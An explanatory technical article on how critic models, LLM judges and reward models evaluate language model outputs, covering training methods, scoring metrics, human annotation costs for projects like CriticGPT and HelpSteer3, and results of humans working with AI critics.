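# Trained critics and stronger models as judges of language model outputs: how they work, what their annotation costs, and how far they transfer across tasks

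## What critics and judges take in, what they give back, and how they are scored

Critics and judges are language models that evaluate text or code written by other language models. A critic writes a critique, which points out faults in an output. A judge returns a verdict, sometimes with an explanation. The verdict may be a score, a label such as "safe", or a choice between two outputs. The model whose output they evaluate is called the generator. Developers use critics and judges to measure how good a generator is, to train it by rewarding highly rated outputs, and to help people find mistakes in its work.

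People used to do all of this, and they still supply the standard against which researchers compare the machines, but they cannot keep up with the volume. One of five software practitioners interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (Stolze and Strässle, 2026) estimated that reviewing an AI-written implementation by hand takes three to four times as long as generating it. Five interviews are too few to establish a ratio for the whole industry, but OpenAI has had a similar problem. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that coding agents quickly produce more than people can check thoroughly, and by October 2025 the company's automatic reviewer was handling over 100,000 outside code changes a day. Difficulty is a separate problem. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and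 colleagues, 2024) argues that as tasks approach the level of olympiad programming, even experts can no longer reliably tell which of two answers is better.

Researchers had automated some of this checking long before language models could do it. BLEU, a 2002 metric for machine translation, and ROUGE, a 2004 metric for summaries, count the words and short runs of words that an output shares with a reference answer, which is a good answer someone wrote in advance. Both take little compute and give the same result every time, but neither measures meaning. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.4 between word-overlap metrics and human ratings of summaries, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

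The errors can be large enough to reverse a ranking. Al-Matham, Darwish and colleagues (2025), in *BALSAM*, scored models on Arabic tasks with BLEU and ROUGE and found that SILMA-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, averaged 0.31 against 0.16 for the far larger DeepSeek V3. When they read the outputs, they saw that SILMA's answers were terse and the other models' were wordy, and the metrics gave short answers higher scores. A language model judge tracked human ratings closely on the same benchmark. In tests on code, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the HumanEval programming problems, found that wrong programs often got higher BLEU scores than correct ones, so it graded programs with unit tests instead.

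Word overlap works for some tasks. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, BLEU correlated at 0.70 with human grades on 45 solutions, though some agreement was likely because the human markers graded against the same reference solution that BLEU used. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) found that conventional metrics did about as well as language model judges on code generation and much better on code summarisation, where a model describes in words what a piece of code does. Overlap can therefore be useful when a reference exists and good answers tend to resemble it. It is less suited to a request such as explaining inflation to a child, which has thousands of good answers that share few words and usually has no reference.

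### One buggy function, four checkers

Suppose the question is to write a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and the generator answers:

```python
def median(xs):
    xs = sorted(xs)
    return xs[len(xs) // 2]
```

This is right for three numbers, but for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 it returns 3 instead of the median, 2.5, which is the mean of the two middle values. Anyone who tests it only on lists of odd length will miss the bug. This is answer A, and answer B is a second attempt that averages the two middle values correctly. The table shows what each kind of checker takes in and gives back, with an invented output for this case.

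| Checker | Mapping | Output on the median function |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | (question, answer) → number | 2.1 |
| Critic | (question, answer) → critique | "For lists of even length this returns the upper middle value: 1, 2, 3, 4 gives 3, should give 2.5." |
| Pointwise judge | (question, answer) → optional explanation, score | "Fails on lists of even length. 4 out of 10." |
| Pairwise judge | (question, answer 1, answer 2) → optional explanation, verdict | "Only answer 2 handles even lengths. Answer 2 is better." |

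A reward model gives the least information. Developers usually build one by replacing the last layers of a language model with a layer that outputs a single number, and then training it on pairs in which people (or another model) have marked one answer as chosen and the other as rejected. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, give the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two scores into the probability that the first answer is the better one:

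$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Here $x$ is the question and $r$ is the score. If answer A gets 2.1 and answer B gets 1.4, the reward model gives A, the buggy function, a probability of about 67% of being preferred. Training minimises $\log(1 + e^{r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{chosen}}})$, which is 1.10 for this mistake and would be 0.40 if the two scores were swapped. Both formulas depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to each score would change neither result. A score of 2.1 on its own therefore does not show whether the function works.

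The critique is the only output in the table meant solely to locate the fault, and a programmer can check it in seconds by running the example. CriticGPT, OpenAI's 2024 critic for code, writes such critiques. However, a critique has no numerical score, and a critic can describe a fault that does not exist.

The pointwise judge's score of four out of ten rates answer A alone, on a scale that a rubric (a written list of criteria) can define. The pairwise verdict ranks B above A but doesn't show whether B is any good; given two broken functions, the judge would normally still choose one. Pairwise judging also requires many more comparisons as the number of answers grows. *RewardAnything* (2025) gives the example of a training method that draws ten answers to each question. Comparing every pair takes 45 comparisons, while a pointwise judge needs ten scores.

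Some systems combine these formats. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes scalar reward models, which output only a number, from semi-scalar ones, which output a critique and a number, and generative ones, which output only text. The paper's own model is generative. It writes a critique, from which a program extracts a whole-number score from 1 to 10 for each answer. Because the model samples its words, a second run can produce a different critique and score, whereas a scalar model mostly gives the same number each time. Adding up the generative model's scores from eight runs gives a finer scale, from 8 to 80.

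A verdict written as text is harder to use as a training signal. A common workaround is to use the probability that the model assigns to its verdict word as the score. *RRC* (2026) found that generative reward models rank answers significantly better than scalar ones but are less suited to scoring them for training. When the model reasons before it decides, the probabilities often collapse and can no longer be used to measure how much better one answer is than another.

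Any of these checkers can serve as a teacher, which is a model, usually a stronger one, whose critiques or verdicts become the training data for another model.

### How developers train a checker

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on inputs paired with the outputs it should produce, making each word of those outputs more probable. For a pairwise judge, the input is the question with both answers, and the output is an explanation that ends in the correct verdict. Huang and colleagues point out that the model learns only from good examples this way.

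Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses both. Each training item holds an input $x$, a better output $y_w$ and a worse output $y_l$, and the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $P_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training, $P_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under a frozen earlier copy, $\beta$ a constant and $\sigma$ the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training raises the probability of the better output relative to the frozen copy and lowers that of the worse one. This is the reward model's loss again, with $\beta$ times the log of the probability ratio standing where the score $r$ stood, which is why DPO needs no separate reward model. To get such items for judges, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On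 the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, had a teacher write several explanations and verdicts for each pair of answers. They then sorted these by whether the verdict matched the known correct one. The matching outputs alone served for supervised fine-tuning, and a matching output set against a failing one made a DPO item.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own outputs during training, receives a reward for each, and shifts towards the outputs that earned more. When the reward comes from a reward model trained on human preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model. A judge can learn from a simpler outcome reward, which is based on a result that a program can check. Liu and colleagues gave their model +1 when its highest score went to the answer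 already known to be best, and −1 otherwise. This method doesn't need a teacher to write explanations, but the reward depends only on the scores, so a correct verdict earns the same whether its explanation is sound or muddled.

Developers can get a checker in four main ways, which differ mostly in where the knowledge of good and bad answers comes from. A critic can learn from human annotations, such as critiques and ratings. A developer can skip training and prompt a stronger model, as the 2023 benchmark MT-Bench did with GPT-4. A smaller judge can learn from a stronger model's verdicts. Or the signal can come from results that a program checks, such as whether the median function passes its tests. In 2024, Huang and colleagues wrote that prompting GPT-4 was expensive, unstable and hard to reproduce, while specialised critics had trouble generalising and invented faults.

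### How researchers score a judge

The most direct measure is accuracy against known labels. RewardBench, a benchmark by Lambert and colleagues, consists of trios of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, with a verifiable reason for the choice. Of these trios, 164 pair a correct Python function with a buggy one, so the median function could be used in one. The reward model scores the two answers separately and gets the trio right if the chosen answer has the higher score, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. *BiasScope* (2026) counts 2,985 trios: 358 on ordinary chat, 456 on hard chat, 740 on safety and 1,431 on reasoning, which includes the code.

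The best open model in the original RewardBench paper already scored 89%, and *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes the benchmark as close to saturated and tilted towards reward models that learned from GPT-4's preferences. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder version in which the model must find one right answer among four in most categories, which lowers the score from random guessing to 25%. Scores dropped by about 20 points. The new version scores reward models and prompted judges on the same scale. A reward model with eight billion parameters scored 84.1, while Google's much more general Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, scored 79.5. However, a high score is not enough to decide which reward model to train with, because Malik and colleagues found that results can fall significantly when the reward model and the generator come from different model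 families.

Pairwise judges have a weakness that plain accuracy can hide, because many of them lean towards whichever answer comes first (or second) in the prompt. Researchers therefore ask twice, with the order swapped, and count a success only if the judge picks the right answer both times. Singh and colleagues write this consistent accuracy as

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{x \in P} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{V}(x) = V^*(x) \wedge \hat{V}(\bar{x}) = V^*(\bar{x})\right]$$

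where $P$ is the set of test pairs, $\bar{x}$ is the pair $x$ in swapped order, $\hat{V}$ is the judge's verdict, $V^*$ is the correct one, and the bracket counts 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. A judge that always picks the first answer gets 50% on plain accuracy over both orders and zero on this measure. One that flips a coin each time gets 25%. A consistent accuracy of 60% is thus a better result than a plain accuracy of 60%, and published figures for judges mix the two. Stability can also vary a great deal between checkers of equal accuracy. In *RMGAP* (2026), a scalar reward model and a large prompted model both chose the better answer about 70% of the time, but on a measure of how consistent their rankings were the first scored 58% and the second 16%.

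For many questions, nobody can say which answer is correct, so judges are scored on how well they agree with people. Researchers report either the share of verdicts that match a human's or a rank correlation, which compares how the judge and humans rank a set of outputs. Agreement is limited because people disagree with each other. Lambert and colleagues put the limit at 60 to 70% on several older preference test sets. A judge that matches 68% of human choices on those sets may have little room to improve, whereas 68% would be a poor score on pairs of correct and buggy functions.

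Critics need other measures, because a critique can list several faults or none. Precision is the share of reported faults that are real, and recall is the share of real faults that the critic reports. If a program has ten bugs and a critic reports eight faults, six of them real, its precision is 75% and its recall 60%. Trębacz and colleagues weigh the two by asking what a reported fault is worth to the person who reads it:

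$$pS - V - (1 - p)F$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the report is right, $S$ the loss it prevents if it is, $V$ the effort of checking it, and $F$ the harm a false alarm does. If a missed bug wastes an hour, checking a report takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten, reporting is worthwhile once $p$ passes about 21%. The threshold rises if false alarms do more harm, for instance because annoyed programmers switch the tool off. OpenAI accepted lower recall in its deployed reviewer for this reason, but it tolerates false alarms in the checks it runs while training a code generator, in order to catch as many errors as possible.

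Recall is the harder of the two to measure, since it requires knowing every fault in advance. When Trębacz and colleagues tested how many bugs their reviewer found with different amounts of compute, they could count only those that people had already confirmed, so the reviewer would have received no credit for finding a genuine bug that everyone had missed.

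## Training a critic on human annotations, and what the annotations cost

The most direct way to get a critic is to pay people to write critiques and train a model to imitate them. OpenAI did this for summaries in 2022. When it trained CriticGPT two years later, it first had people insert bugs into the code, so someone already knew of at least one fault in most of the answers the critic learned from. Nearly all the expense specific to each project was people's time, which can be roughly estimated from the published data.

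### Summaries: people write the critiques

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) worked on topic-based summarisation, in which a model reads a passage and summarises one aspect of it, such as the setting of a story. OpenAI paid annotators by the hour, and they wrote over 6,000 questions of this kind about more than 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. The researchers collected the data in three rounds, because annotators could not criticise a model's answers until there was a model to write them.

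In the first round, annotators read a passage, wrote one to eight questions about it, and answered each in up to a paragraph. OpenAI trained a model on these answers.

In the second round, annotators saw several of that model's answers to each question. They rated each answer from 1 to 7, ranked the answers, and wrote critiques, starting with the most serious fault. Each critique had to make a single, specific point and carry a severity from minor to critical. For many critiques, the annotator also wrote a refinement, which is a new version of the answer with the fault repaired. For example, the model summarised the setting of a story about a quiet king named Steve as a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the answer should mention that this is a video game, and the refinement added Minecraft. The critiques also provided a yes-or-no label for whether each answer had flaws, without extra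 annotation. Annotators had to write a critique for any answer they rated below 7, and an answer with no critique counted as free of flaws.

In the third round, a newly trained model wrote 8 to 16 critiques of an answer. Annotators marked the ones that pointed out a real shortcoming, and could add a better critique if they thought of one.

| What the annotators supplied | Training items, topic-based summaries | Training items, other summary and question-answering tasks |
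|---|---|---|
| Answers | 6,235 | 43,285 |
| Labels: does the answer have a flaw? | 31,279 | 55,042 |
| Critiques | 15,277 | 19,194 |
| Labels: is the critique helpful? | 41,724 | 0 |
| Refinements | 14,323 | 19,194 |

In this way, about 6,200 written answers became roughly 109,000 training items. The data in the right-hand column comes mostly from early in the project, before OpenAI settled on topic-based summaries, and the team kept it in the training data.

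A single model then learned all of these tasks together by supervised fine-tuning, in one pass over the data. The loss counted only the words that a person had written. When the model practised critiques, for example, it got no credit for predicting the passage or the answer under criticism. Saunders and colleagues chose joint training so that the critic would have the same knowledge as the generator. For the yes-or-no tasks they read a score directly from the model's probabilities:

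$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Yes}]}{\Pr[\text{Yes}]+\Pr[\text{No}]}$$

The model writes a critique whenever someone asks for one, even of a perfect answer. The score for "does the answer have a flaw?" therefore helps decide whether to ask for a critique, and the score for "is the critique helpful?" helps decide whether to keep it.

People rated the resulting critiques helpful more often than those from an InstructGPT-type model, which OpenAI had built from the same pre-trained model and trained to follow instructions in general. They rated human critiques well above both. The InstructGPT-type model did better than Saunders and colleagues had expected for a model not trained to write critiques, an early sign that prompting alone might replace some of this annotation.

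A model that learns only to reproduce human critiques, though, is unlikely to write one that no annotator would have written. Reinforcement learning can get past this limit, but it needs people to judge which of two critiques is better. Saunders and colleagues found that annotators agreed on these comparisons only about 75% of the time, no more often than they agreed on which of two answers was better. By this measure, critiques were no easier to assess than answers, although the case for critics depends on their being easier.

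### Code: people plant the bugs

CriticGPT is OpenAI's attempt to make the comparison of critiques easier. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, started from questions and answers in the data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, keeping those where at least half the lines of the answer were Python. For most of them a contractor then edited the answer to break it. One of the paper's examples is a function that should return a list of *n* empty lists:

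```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[] for _ in range(n)]
```

The contractor changed the second line:

```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n
```

Both versions print the same thing, but the altered one returns the same inner list *n* times, so adding an item to one list adds it to all of them. The contractor then wrote a description of the bug as if they had caught it in code review, which served as a reference critique.

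A critic learns little from bugs that any model can spot, so contractors also tested each bug against an existing critic. They sampled three critiques, and if all three identified the bug, they were supposed to insert a subtler one. OpenAI did not enforce this rule strictly, but the bugs became noticeably harder for both researchers and models to find. The team replaced the critic used for this test twice during collection, so much of the data was hard for ChatGPT and much was hard for an early CriticGPT.

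The same contractor then compared four critiques of the broken program, three from models and one that was their own description. They scored each from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the planted bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick or an imaginary fault, how concise it was, and how good it was overall. Contractors occasionally admitted that a model had done better, but independent raters later showed that they tended to overrate their own critiques.

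The remaining steps follow the RLHF recipe from the previous section. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings, using all of the critique comparisons and as much ordinary ChatGPT preference data as its computing budget allowed. It then trained the critic to write critiques that this reward model scored highly. For this it used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning that limits how much each update can change the model.

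A final step takes place when the critic is in use. CriticGPT's critiques consist of quoted passages of code, each followed by a comment, and a search procedure forces the model to keep quoting and commenting. It samples four critiques, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, samples four continuations of each, and repeats this until it has 28 candidates. It returns the one with the highest value of

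$$r + \lambda h$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $h$ the number of quoted passages and $\lambda$ a constant that the developer sets. Suppose one critique has two comments and a score of 1.5, and another has five comments and a score of 1.0. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the short critique wins by 1.7 to 1.5, and with $\lambda = 0.3$ the long one wins by 2.5 to 2.1. A developer can therefore trade precision for recall without retraining anything.

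### Why raters needed a known bug

For a smaller part of the data, OpenAI skipped the planting and asked people to compare critiques of ordinary ChatGPT code. Comparing the two parts of the data shows what the planting added.

A rater who sees the altered list function without knowing its history might have to compare two critiques, one about the function's undescriptive name and one about the inner lists all being the same object. A rater who doesn't know how Python handles this may find the second critique obscure and the first reasonable. If neither mentions the real bug, the rater may never learn that there was one, and ends up ranking the critiques by style. The person who planted the bug can see immediately which critiques found it. Many unaltered answers also contain no serious fault, so a critic can learn little from them.

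The agreement figures fit this account. McAleese and colleagues found that raters agreed far more on whether a critique had caught a planted bug than on whether it was comprehensive, nitpicked or invented a problem. Raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall when they reviewed poorly rated ChatGPT code with no reference bug, but disagreed much less when the code had a planted bug.

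Lower agreement between raters gives the critic a weaker training signal. Assume that one critique in each pair really is better, and that each rater picks it with probability $a$, independently of the others. Two raters then agree with probability $a^2 + (1-a)^2$. The 75% agreement that Saunders and colleagues saw corresponds to $a \approx 0.85$, so about 15% of the labels are wrong. If agreement fell to 60%, $a$ would be about 0.72 and 28% of the labels would be wrong. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the score gap that best fits the labels is $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$, which would shrink from 1.76 to 0.96. The reward model would learn a smaller difference between good and bad critiques, and the critic would then train against its scores.

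McAleese and colleagues also trained critics only on comparisons of unaltered code. These critics were much worse at finding both planted bugs and natural ones that people had previously caught in ChatGPT's output. The team suspected that the low agreement between raters was the cause. The test has two weaknesses. GPT-4 did the scoring instead of people, and leaving out the planted bugs may have left the critics with less than half of the data, in which case some of the drop would come from having fewer examples.

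People who plant bugs don't break code in quite the way that models do. The planted bugs were more severe on average than natural ones and harder for people to find. Before the search step was added, CriticGPT learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues proposed training models to insert the bugs instead, which could make the bugs more natural and would remove much of the human work.

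### Counting the hours

OpenAI did not publish the number of examples in CriticGPT's training set, but we can estimate it by dividing the published total length of the texts by their average length. The questions with planted bugs total 798,900 tokens (words or pieces of words) and average 109.58 tokens each, so there are about 7,300 of them. The answers and human critiques give nearly the same number. The same division gives about 5,700 unaltered examples and roughly 21,900 model critiques of the programs with planted bugs, or three per program, as the procedure requires.

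The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, by their own account. When they reviewed an answer from scratch and wrote a critique, the median time was about 50 minutes. If every planted-bug example took that long, the total would be

$$7{,}300 \times \tfrac{50}{60} \approx 6{,}100 \text{ hours},$$

or three people working full time for a year. At an assumed rate of $50 an hour, this comes to about $300,000.

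This is an illustration, not OpenAI's actual figure, because the paper gives no time for inserting the bugs. Contractors who insert a bug save time because they don't have to search for it, but they have to devise one that a critic can miss, test it, describe it and rank four critiques. At 20 minutes an example the total would be 2,400 hours, and at two hours it would be 14,600. All these figures exclude the 5,700 unaltered examples, where contractors compared four model critiques each, and the checks by more experienced reviewers, who went over a median of 14% of each contractor's tasks.

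Critiquing summaries takes less time than critiquing code. Saunders and colleagues put the time for their task at up to about ten minutes. At ten minutes each, the 15,277 critiques of topic-based summaries would have taken around 2,500 hours, and the real total was probably lower because annotators usually wrote several in one sitting. The difference between ten minutes and fifty has less to do with the length of a critique than with how hard it is to find something to criticize. A reviewer of code may have to run the program or read a library's manual before writing anything.

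McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT, without its search step, with ChatGPT models of different sizes prompted to write critiques. By a simple extrapolation, a prompted model would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training compute to catch as many planted bugs. For a model of GPT-4's size, that would cost far more than a few thousand hours of contractors' time. The comparison favours CriticGPT because it was trained on planted bugs, but the difference in cost is so large that annotation would probably still be the cheaper way to catch natural bugs.

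### Cheaper labels and longer comments

Critiques are the most informative kind of annotation and among the slowest to produce. Several projects have collected simpler annotations or gathered critiques in other ways.

PRM800K, which OpenAI released in 2023 with the paper *Let's Verify Step by Step*, contains about 800,000 labels on the individual steps of 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems. Annotators mark each step as correct, incorrect or neutral and stop at the first mistake. Labelling a step takes one click, and the labels show where a solution went wrong but not why. Annotators still need mathematical skill to check the steps, and the method only suits outputs, such as maths solutions, that divide into steps a person can check one at a time. A summary can fail by omitting something, which leaves no wrong step to mark.

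Meta trained Shepherd, a 2023 critic with seven billion parameters, on a little over a thousand critiques written by paid annotators and on discussions from Stack Exchange and Reddit, where people criticise each other's answers without pay. Forum comments need heavy filtering, and they exist only for subjects that people debate online.

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these collections of written feedback. Over 7,000 annotators in more than 80 countries commented on 81,642 model responses. Each comment had to open with a fixed sentence rating the response's helpfulness on a five-step scale from "not" to "perfectly", and then explain the rating, for a total of 50 to 250 words. Three to five people commented on each response. An annotator who disagreed with all the others was usually mistaken, so the team kept only the three comments whose ratings agreed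 most, and dropped the response if even those were far apart. At a guess of only five minutes each, the remaining comments, around 245,000, would have taken more than 20,000 hours to write, over three times the estimate for CriticGPT's planted bugs.

OpenAI dealt with disagreement between annotators by having CriticGPT's contractors plant the faults themselves, so they knew what was wrong. HelpSteer3 instead pays several people to annotate each response, which averages out the errors of people who don't know in advance what is wrong. This works for any request, including an essay or a travel plan, where planting a definite fault is hard.

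Wang and colleagues used the comments to train a critic and paired it with a second model that edits responses using the critiques. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the original responses scored 85.0. An editor that saw the critiques raised the score to 86.4, while one trained on the same edits without critiques lowered it to 84.5. The margins of error are about 1.5 points either way, so this is modest evidence that the critiques helped. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of easier requests, the editor without critiques scored higher, 67.4 to 64.4.

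Much of what the critic wrote described the quality of a response without naming anything to fix, and the team estimated that only about two in ten of its critiques were useful to an editor. The instructions probably contributed, since they asked annotators to assess overall helpfulness, while OpenAI's asked for specific faults.

### What critiques add to preference labels

Most developers already have preference data, which records people's choices but not their reasons. They have to decide whether written critiques are worth buying as well. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October 2026 with 60,000 pairs of answers. All the pairs had preference labels, but only 12,000 also had human critiques, which came from the HelpSteer3 project.

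Outcome rewards ignore the quality of a judge's explanation, and with just two possible verdicts, muddled explanations often lead to the right one. EnGRICH therefore adds a reward for the explanation. A stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max, first turns each human critique into a short rubric of key points. A helper model learns from these to write a rubric for any pair of answers, including the 48,000 pairs that no human had criticised. A second helper then checks the judge's explanation against the rubric, marking each point as matched, missing or incorrect. With $m$, $u$ and $e$ as the numbers of each, the explanation scores

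$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

An explanation that gets two points right, omits one and misstates one has $q = 4/7$, or about 0.57. The judge receives $1 + 0.5q$ for a correct verdict, here about 1.29, and 0 for a wrong verdict in the proper format, no matter how good its reasoning is.

The table gives two base models' average scores across seven benchmarks for judges. "Preference labels only" means reinforcement learning that rewards only the verdict.

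| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the 12,000 human critiques | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Preference labels only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| RM-NLHF, an earlier method that also uses human critiques | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

EnGRICH gained about three points over preference labels alone, but not all of that comes from the human critiques. The method also gives the judge a second attempt, with hints from the rubric, when all its verdicts on a pair are wrong, and it uses a much stronger model to write the first rubrics. In a cleaner test, Li and colleagues varied only the number of pairs with critiques, from zero to 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000. Scores rose as critiques were added, with gains even at 3,000.

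The other rows suggest that how a developer uses critiques matters more than having them. Training the smaller judge to imitate them made it worse than leaving it untrained. RM-NLHF, which rewards an explanation for resembling the human one, scored almost the same as training on preference labels alone. When Li and colleagues restricted their rewards for explanations to the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, the averages fell to about 67.2 and 67.4, which eliminated the gain for Gemma3-12B. Most of the benefit came from extending what the critiques contained to the other 48,000 pairs.

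The critiques had a clearer effect on the explanations. Without the reward for matching the rubric, 34% of the smaller judge's correct verdicts came with an explanation that largely missed the human annotator's main arguments, compared with 28% with the reward. A developer who needs only verdicts may decide that a three-point gain doesn't justify paying for 12,000 written critiques, but one who wants people to read and act on the explanations has more reason to pay for them.

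### What has to be collected again for the next task

The critiques are tied most closely to their task. A model learns about summaries from a remark that a summary leaves out Minecraft, and about short Python functions from a bug planted in one. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) gives two such limits in CriticGPT's training, which used quite short answers and errors that a comment can point out in one place. A critic for a coding agent that changes twenty files would need bugs caused by inconsistencies between two files, and contractors would take far longer than 50 minutes to plant and describe some of those.

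Judgments about critiques also go out of date, because they depend on the models that wrote the critiques. Saunders and colleagues could not collect helpfulness labels until they had a working critic, and those labels cover that critic's mistakes. CriticGPT's rankings came from many versions of the model over several months, and a later model might catch a bug that ChatGPT missed at the start of the project. A team that moves to a stronger generator may be able to reuse its old bugs, but it will need new comparisons of critiques from its new critic.

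New subjects also require new annotators. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues recruited separate pools for science, code and languages other than English, and required degrees or professional experience for the first two. General experience in a field may not be enough. CriticGPT's contractors knew Python well but sometimes missed bugs because they didn't know the particular library.

A developer moving to a new task can reuse the procedure, the rating forms, the pre-trained model and general preference data, which OpenAI mixed into CriticGPT's reward model. Some of the critic's skill also transfers. CriticGPT found faults in answers that contained no code, and EnGRICH's judges, whose human critiques covered general, scientific, coding and multilingual requests, improved on a creative-writing benchmark that supplied none of their training data. The smaller model's score rose from 56.1 to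 61.2. Developers can also reuse old annotations in bulk, as Google did in 2024 when it trained the judge FLAMe on human judgments that other researchers had already published. The hardest expense to avoid is a set of known faults in the new kind of output, because without one the developer can't measure how many faults the critic misses.

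## What trained critics add to human checking

A critic that finds faults on its own may add little to a person's work, because the person might have found the same faults anyway or might reject the critique. OpenAI tested people working with critics on summaries in 2022 and on code in 2024, and both times they found more faults than people working without one. Those critics were far weaker than the models of late 2026, so the percentages from these tests are better evidence of how people use critiques than of what a critic can find today. The newer evidence comes mostly from AI code review, which many software projects now use every day.

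### Summaries with a hidden flaw

Saunders and colleagues gave annotators a question and a summary and asked for as many different critiques as they could think of. Half worked alone, while the other half also saw eight distinct critiques from the model, ranked from most to least helpful by the model's own scores. These annotators could click a button to copy a critique into their form and then edit it.

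Each question came with three summaries. The model wrote one. A person wrote the other two, one honestly and one to mislead with a flaw that was hard to spot. The passages were long, and annotators had instructions to read only as much as they needed.

Unaided annotators found something to criticise in 54% of the model's summaries, and annotators aided by the critic did so in 78%. The average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7 with aid. These results don't show that the critic was right, since a person who sees eight complaints may accept some bad ones. The misleading summaries are a better test, because their writers knew what the flaw was and could check whether annotators had found it. Aided annotators found it 45% of the time and unaided ones 27%. Each figure has a standard error of about five points, so the gap is unlikely to be chance, though its size is uncertain.

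The writers also judged whether each critique was valid. The valid share was similar with the critic's help (71%) and without it (73%), but help raised the number of valid critiques per summary from 0.62 to 0.96. These figures imply that invalid critiques also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, so the result is better if someone checks the critiques afterwards.

Most of the additional critiques were about minor faults, but annotators also found more major and critical ones. Even when shown eight suggestions, they missed more than half of the planted flaws.

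### CriticGPT alone and with a human partner

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on code with planted bugs and on ChatGPT-written code with natural bugs that a contractor had already caught. Other contractors compared critiques without knowing who or what had written them, and preferred CriticGPT's to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on natural bugs. The lower figure is the better guide to ordinary use because CriticGPT was trained mostly on planted bugs.

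The human critics were experienced contractors, but not the best reviewers available. McAleese and colleagues thought the contractors did worse than the models mainly because they wrote fewer comments, secondly because they had gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries, and thirdly because the bugs were difficult.

In the team condition, contractors started with a form that already contained CriticGPT's comments. They often kept a comment unchanged or deleted it, and less often added their own. The teams' critiques were much more comprehensive than those of people alone, and about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's but more than those of people alone.

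Raters preferred the teams' critiques to human ones 60% of the time, compared with 63% for the critic alone, so adding a person did not improve on the critic. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) concludes that CriticGPT could not help teams exceed its own performance. That conclusion is fair for overall preference and the number of bugs caught, but it leaves out the contractors' main contribution, which was removing false alarms.

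McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first contractor had rated flawless, most of which weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave such a low rating to only 6% of answers first rated flawless.

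The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, while the 6% covers answers with no such filter, so the two figures do not show a fourfold improvement. If the critic flagged a quarter of all the answers, the serious problems found among them would amount to 6% of the total, the same as a second reading would find. The critic would still have saved people from rereading the other three quarters. The result is therefore good evidence that a code critic can direct attention usefully outside code, but weaker evidence that it helps people notice more problems in the answers they read. On hard competition problems, CriticGPT gave contractors no significant help.

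### Missed faults and false alarms

Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an imaginary one. Reinforcement learning had made CriticGPT's critiques cautious. On natural bugs, without its search step, they were more precise than ChatGPT's but could be less comprehensive.

The search step described in the previous section, which McAleese and colleagues call Force Sampling Beam Search, lets a developer get more or fewer comments by changing $\lambda$, the bonus for each highlighted passage. If $\lambda$ is 0.2, a further comment that lowers the reward model's score by 0.15 is worth including, and one that lowers it by 0.3 is not. The score limits bad comments provided the reward model can identify them.

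McAleese and colleagues tried four values of $\lambda$, which gave averages of two, three, four and five highlighted passages. As $\lambda$ rose, critiques became more comprehensive but also contained more false claims. The same search made ordinary ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive too, but they never reached CriticGPT's precision, so the search didn't replace the training.

The team did not know which setting would be best for labelling training data. Finding out would have meant collecting a separate dataset and training a separate model at each setting, which was too expensive.

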